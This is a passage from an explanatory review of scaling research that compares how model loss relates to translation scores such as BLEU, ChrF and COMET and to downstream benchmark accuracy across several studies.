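Once a model has about 690 million parameters, further growth can lower its loss on source-original sets by less than 0.05 per token. For a 20-token reference, this is less than 1.0 in total log probability, so the reference becomes at most 2.7 times as probable. Beam search could easily return the same translation as before. A model of this size has more loss left to remove on target-original sets, so it makes sense that BLEU keeps rising there.

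Small gains in prediction can explain why BLEU levels off but not why it falls. The most likely causes of the fall are larger models' more natural wording and beam settings that suit smaller models. On target-original sets, natural wording would raise BLEU, and large gains in prediction could hide any harm from the search. On source-original sets, natural wording would lower BLEU, and the small gains in prediction would do little to offset the drop. Together, these effects would produce both patterns, but Ghorbani and colleagues tested none of them.

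Researchers could easily check the role of the references by using Freitag and colleagues' public paraphrased references for the WMT 2019 news set to score the translations that the Google team released. If the largest models then overtake the mid-sized ones, reference style is probably the cause. If they still score lower, decoding becomes the most likely cause, and testing that would require access to the models to tune the beam search for each size.

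## Do other studies find the same mismatch?

Only one of four other studies that compared loss with translation quality found BLEU falling while loss improved. In that study, *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) varied the text that a model reads before it learns to translate, not the size of the model. The other three studies mostly found that loss and quality improve together. In *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021) trained small models on varying amounts of data. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) trained models that each handled two language pairs. In *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2024) used models without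 an encoder.

The studies used several scores besides BLEU. ChrF counts overlapping character sequences, so it gives partial credit for a word with the wrong ending. COMET is a neural score, trained on human ratings, that compares the output with both the source and the reference. CometKiwi is a version of COMET that needs no reference.

| Study | What varied | Model size | Quality as loss fell |
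|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Model size, amount of data | 393,000 to 56 million | BLEU rose |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Model size, share of each language pair | 19 million to 1 billion | ChrF and BLEURT rose |
| Caillaut and colleagues | Model size | 70 million to 6.9 billion | BLEU rose, CometKiwi fell on financial text |
| Isik and colleagues | Amount and language of pretraining text | 770 million and 3 billion | BLEU and COMET usually rose, but sometimes fell for English–French |

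### An exponential law for small models

Gordon and colleagues translated German, Russian and Chinese into English. For a given language pair and vocabulary, they found that

$$\text{BLEU} \approx C e^{-kL}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $C$ and $k$ are fitted constants. Under this formula, a given drop in loss always multiplies BLEU by the same factor. If $k$ were 2, for example, a drop of 0.1 would raise BLEU by 22%, whether the loss started at 3 or at 2. Splitting the text into tokens differently changed $C$ but not $k$. The relationship became noisier below 15 BLEU.

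Ghorbani and colleagues fitted a power law to their target-original sets instead, but over a narrow range the two formulas are hard to tell apart. As the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.85, an exponential law with $k = 2.3$ gives the same 12% rise in BLEU as a power law with an exponent of 2.

Gordon and colleagues suggest a reason for the exponential form. Since perplexity $P$ is $e^L$, their formula is the same as

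$$\text{BLEU} \approx C\left(\frac{1}{P}\right)^k$$

and $1/P$ is the typical probability that the model gives to a reference token. If the model wrote its translation by drawing tokens at random from its probabilities, roughly that share of them would match the reference. Gordon and colleagues offer this only as intuition, because they decoded with beam search and BLEU also counts longer sequences. The difference between sampling and beam search matters, because in the invented example with wordings A and B the model with the lower loss came out ahead only when it sampled.

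The test data may also have helped produce a steady relationship. It combined a WMT news set from 2016 with 2,500 lines of film and television subtitles, and the paper does not report the original language of each part. WMT's news sets before 2019 generally included sentences translated in both directions. Many of the subtitles probably come from English-language films, which would make them target-original for translation into English. A mixed set like this could hide a decline in BLEU on one part of the data. If BLEU rose by three points on a target-original half and fell by one on a source-original half, the combined score would still rise by about one.

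Model size is a simpler explanation. Gordon and colleagues' largest model had 56 million non-embedding parameters, fewer than any model in the Google study, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that the two studies cover different ranges. BLEU on Google's source-original sets declined only beyond a certain model size, so Gordon and colleagues' models were probably too small to show the effect on any test set.

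They also combined their law with one for how loss falls as training data grows. From this, they estimated that spending about $60,000 on new translations would roughly double the available Tagalog–English or Swahili–English data and add 10 to 15 BLEU points. They warn that the relationship between loss and BLEU is noisy for datasets this small. But models trained on so little data are far from their lowest achievable loss, so the mismatch that Google found is unlikely to affect the estimate.

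### BLEURT on the 2019 news set

Fernandes and colleagues worked at sizes closer to Google's. Four of the five researchers had also worked on the Google study, and they again trained on large amounts of Google's web data, with 600 million sentences for each language pair out of English. They trained over 200 models, some translating from English into German and Chinese, some from English into German and French, and some from German and Chinese into English. The share of training examples from each language pair varied from 0% to 100%.

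On English–German sentences held out from the web data, ChrF was almost linear in loss. This does not contradict the Google result, because the web data is not reliably source-original.

The BLEURT result is harder to reconcile with Google's. Fernandes and colleagues also found BLEURT almost linear in loss for their English–German translations of WMT's 2019 news set. The standard English–German version of this set is source-original, the kind on which BLEURT scores fell for Google's largest models.

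The two findings may still be compatible, because few of the multilingual models were large enough to show a decline. Fernandes and colleagues found that, for translation out of English, a model with $N$ parameters and a share $p$ of its training examples in one language pair performs about as well on that pair as a model with $pN$ parameters trained only on that pair. For example, a model with 1 billion parameters and half its training examples in English-to-German translates into German about as well as a German-only model with 500 million.

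In the Google study, the reducible loss on source-original sets became very small at about 690 million parameters. The multilingual study had eight model sizes and eight nonzero shares, for 64 possible combinations. Only five of these are equivalent to a dedicated model above 690 million parameters, and none goes much beyond 1 billion, whereas Google's models went up to about 3 billion. Because most of the models are smaller and their losses vary widely, the overall trend could look almost linear even if BLEURT levelled off or dipped slightly for the largest ones. But if the decline begins well below 1 billion parameters, it should appear in the models trained only on German, and the two studies would really conflict.

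### Translation with only a decoder

Caillaut and colleagues went well beyond this range. They trained six decoder-only models to translate between eight European languages, using general text and a smaller amount of financial text. BLEU rose with every increase in size, on both kinds of text:

| Model | BLEU, general | BLEU, financial | COMET, financial | CometKiwi, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
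| 70 million | 29.6 | 44.6 | 87.0 | 80.9 |
| 160 million | 32.4 | 49.0 | 88.3 | 81.8 |
| 410 million | 33.6 | 50.9 | 88.6 | 81.7 |
| 610 million | 34.1 | 52.0 | 88.9 | 81.7 |
| 1 billion | 34.4 | 53.3 | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| 6.9 billion | 36.1 | 58.3 | 89.6 | 81.4 |

On financial text, CometKiwi peaked and then fell as model size increased. The peak is at 610 million parameters in the paper's text but at 160 million in its figures. Average COMET also fell slightly from the second-largest model to the largest, although BLEU rose by five points.

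This mismatch differs from Google's, where BLEU was the score that fell. Caillaut and colleagues suspect that CometKiwi is unreliable on financial translations because it was trained mainly on general text. Alternatively, BLEU may exaggerate the improvement. Financial documents are formulaic, and larger models may simply get better at reproducing the references' wording. The scores for Tower 7B, a language model adapted for translation but not trained on these documents, fit this explanation. On financial text, it scored 38.9 BLEU, well below even the 70-million-parameter model, but its CometKiwi score of 82.7 was higher than any of the six models' scores.

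The steady rise in BLEU on general text is weak evidence against the Google finding because Caillaut and colleagues do not separate source-original from target-original sentences. Their largest model was also probably short of training data, unlike Google's. According to their fitted law, the 610-million-parameter model would match the largest model's loss if it trained on only twice as much data.

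### More pretraining, lower BLEU

Isik and colleagues kept model size fixed and studied how translation quality changed as the amount of pretraining text grew. They pretrained a T5 encoder-decoder model with 3 billion parameters on web text in one or two languages, saving copies at different points. They then fine-tuned these copies on sentence pairs to translate from English into German, French or Romanian.

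When the pretraining text was half English and half the target language, both loss and BLEU improved steadily. Loss on the translation task followed a power law with a floor. BLEU followed what the paper calls a log law:

$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\log(A \cdot D_p^{\alpha})\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $D_p$ is the amount of pretraining text, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The part inside the outer brackets equals $\log A + \alpha \log D_p$, so it grows by the same amount each time $D_p$ doubles. Each doubling adds the same number of BLEU points if $\beta$ is 1, and fewer than the previous doubling if $\beta$ is below 1, as in eight of the nine fits for these balanced mixes. Isik and colleagues fitted the constants to the four points with the least pretraining and used the later ones to check the predictions.

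To describe how well the pretraining text suits a translation task, they defined an alignment score:

$$\mathcal{A} = P_s P_t + 0.7\,P_s + 0.8\,P_t$$

$P_s$ and $P_t$ are the shares of the source and target languages in the pretraining text. An even mix of the two languages scores $0.25 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 1$. English text alone scores 0.7 for translation out of English.

With English-only pretraining and either 42 million or 210 million tokens of English–French fine-tuning data, BLEU stopped following its trend beyond a certain amount of pretraining. It fluctuated and sometimes fell, while loss on the same translation task kept improving. COMET behaved like BLEU, and the same pattern appeared with a smaller model of 770 million parameters. With the full 21 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, pretraining made little difference to BLEU.

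The brevity penalty was 1 throughout, so the change in BLEU came from n-gram precision. The fall in COMET suggests that the change wasn't only in exact wording, although COMET also uses the references.

Isik and colleagues attribute the break to poor alignment between pretraining and task, but their own score does not predict when it happens:

| Pretraining text | Alignment score | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU |
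|---|---|---|---|
| Half English, half target language | 1.0 | Follows the law | Follows the law |
| Target language only | 0.8 | Follows the law | Follows the law |
| English only | 0.7 | Follows the law | Breaks |
| One language, neither English nor the target | 0 | Follows the law | Breaks |

The break occurred for French whenever the pretraining text contained no French, but it did not occur for German even when the text was entirely French or Romanian. Something about the English–French task or data must therefore also matter, but the study does not identify it.

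The results also show that the exponential law relating BLEU to loss does not always hold. The two were closely related for English–German, much as Gordon and colleagues had found. For English–French, the relationship was often irregular, and in some cases BLEU rose while loss got worse.

This is the same kind of mismatch as Google's, since both studies measured loss and BLEU on the translation task itself. But Google's appeared as models grew, while Isik and colleagues' appeared as a model of fixed size was pretrained on more text. A poor choice of pretraining language cannot explain the decline in Google's models, because they trained on sentence pairs from the start. Nor can beam settings that suit only smaller models explain the break Isik and colleagues found, since their model's size never changed. The style of the reference translations could play some part in both, but it would not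 easily explain why adding French to the pretraining text makes the break disappear.

### Does loss predict what language models can do?

For general-purpose language models, researchers usually measure loss on ordinary text and performance on benchmarks, such as sets of exam questions. These two measures are less closely related than loss and BLEU are in translation, because they use different texts and often different kinds of task. Recent studies disagree about how much this difference matters.

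Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that performance could be predicted from loss. They found that performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the others, performance declined, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

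Lower loss can still help on the 61% of tasks outside the 39% figure. For example, a task counts as irregular if models stay near chance and then improve suddenly as loss falls. Performance on such a task is hard to forecast, but it does not get worse as loss improves.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison. They compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, by how well the models answered questions in conversations at a given loss. RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4, but C4 looked better when it was measured on computer code. Experimental setup mattered too. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell irregularly in one group's experiments but improved smoothly in another's.

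A team at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They predicted accuracy directly from the computing power used in training, without going through loss:

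$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. $C$ is training computation, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted for each benchmark. If $\alpha$ were 0.2, ten times the computation would raise $Q$ from 50% to about 65%.

They fitted this law to smaller training runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average relative error across the twelve benchmarks was 4.7%. In a separate comparison, the direct method had an error of 2.0%, while two methods that first predicted loss and then converted it into accuracy had errors of 6.4% and 6.7%.

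Loss still tracked accuracy closely in these experiments, with fitted curves explaining over 95% of the variance. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to predicting in two steps, since a mistake in predicting loss carries over into the prediction of accuracy. Their conditions also favoured a regular pattern, because the main experiments used one mix of training data and one training recipe, and the fit left out results less than five percentage points above chance. A repeat with different training data gave similar curves on eight benchmarks, but these models stayed near chance on code and mathematics.

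Loss did much worse at comparing models from different developers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to rank 18 reasoning models from six families on difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. The ranking by loss on web text had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the ranking by actual performance. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.)

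They then compared each model's predictions with stronger models' worked solutions to the test problems. They recorded measures such as how often the next token of the solution was among the model's top five choices and how uncertain the model was at each step. A combination of these measures, fitted on some of the tests and checked on others, reached a correlation of 0.81. Measuring loss on suitable text was not enough by itself, since an existing method based on a weighted loss over worked solutions reached only 0.33.

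Patel and colleagues also tried to forecast the final accuracy of a single 7-billion-parameter model from early in its training. Across ten simpler benchmarks, forecasts from loss had a typical error of 0.059, or about six percentage points, compared with 0.024 for forecasts from the new measures. Loss still gave the best forecast on three of the ten. The researchers did not test translation.

Much of the disagreement comes from what varies between the models. The 18 reasoning models differed in their training data and in how their developers refined them after pretraining, whereas the Apple team held most of this constant. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a later paper co-written by the 39% paper's lead author, makes a similar distinction. It cites evidence that models pretrained on the same data have the same capabilities whenever they have the same loss, even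 if their size or architecture differs, and it relies on this as an assumption.

That claim is compatible with the irregular trends in the earlier paper, because two models with equal loss could perform equally well on a task even if a third model with lower loss performed worse. But the Google translation models may be an exception to the claim. They all learned from the same data, yet on target-original sets the models with larger encoders had higher BLEU than those with larger decoders at the same test loss.
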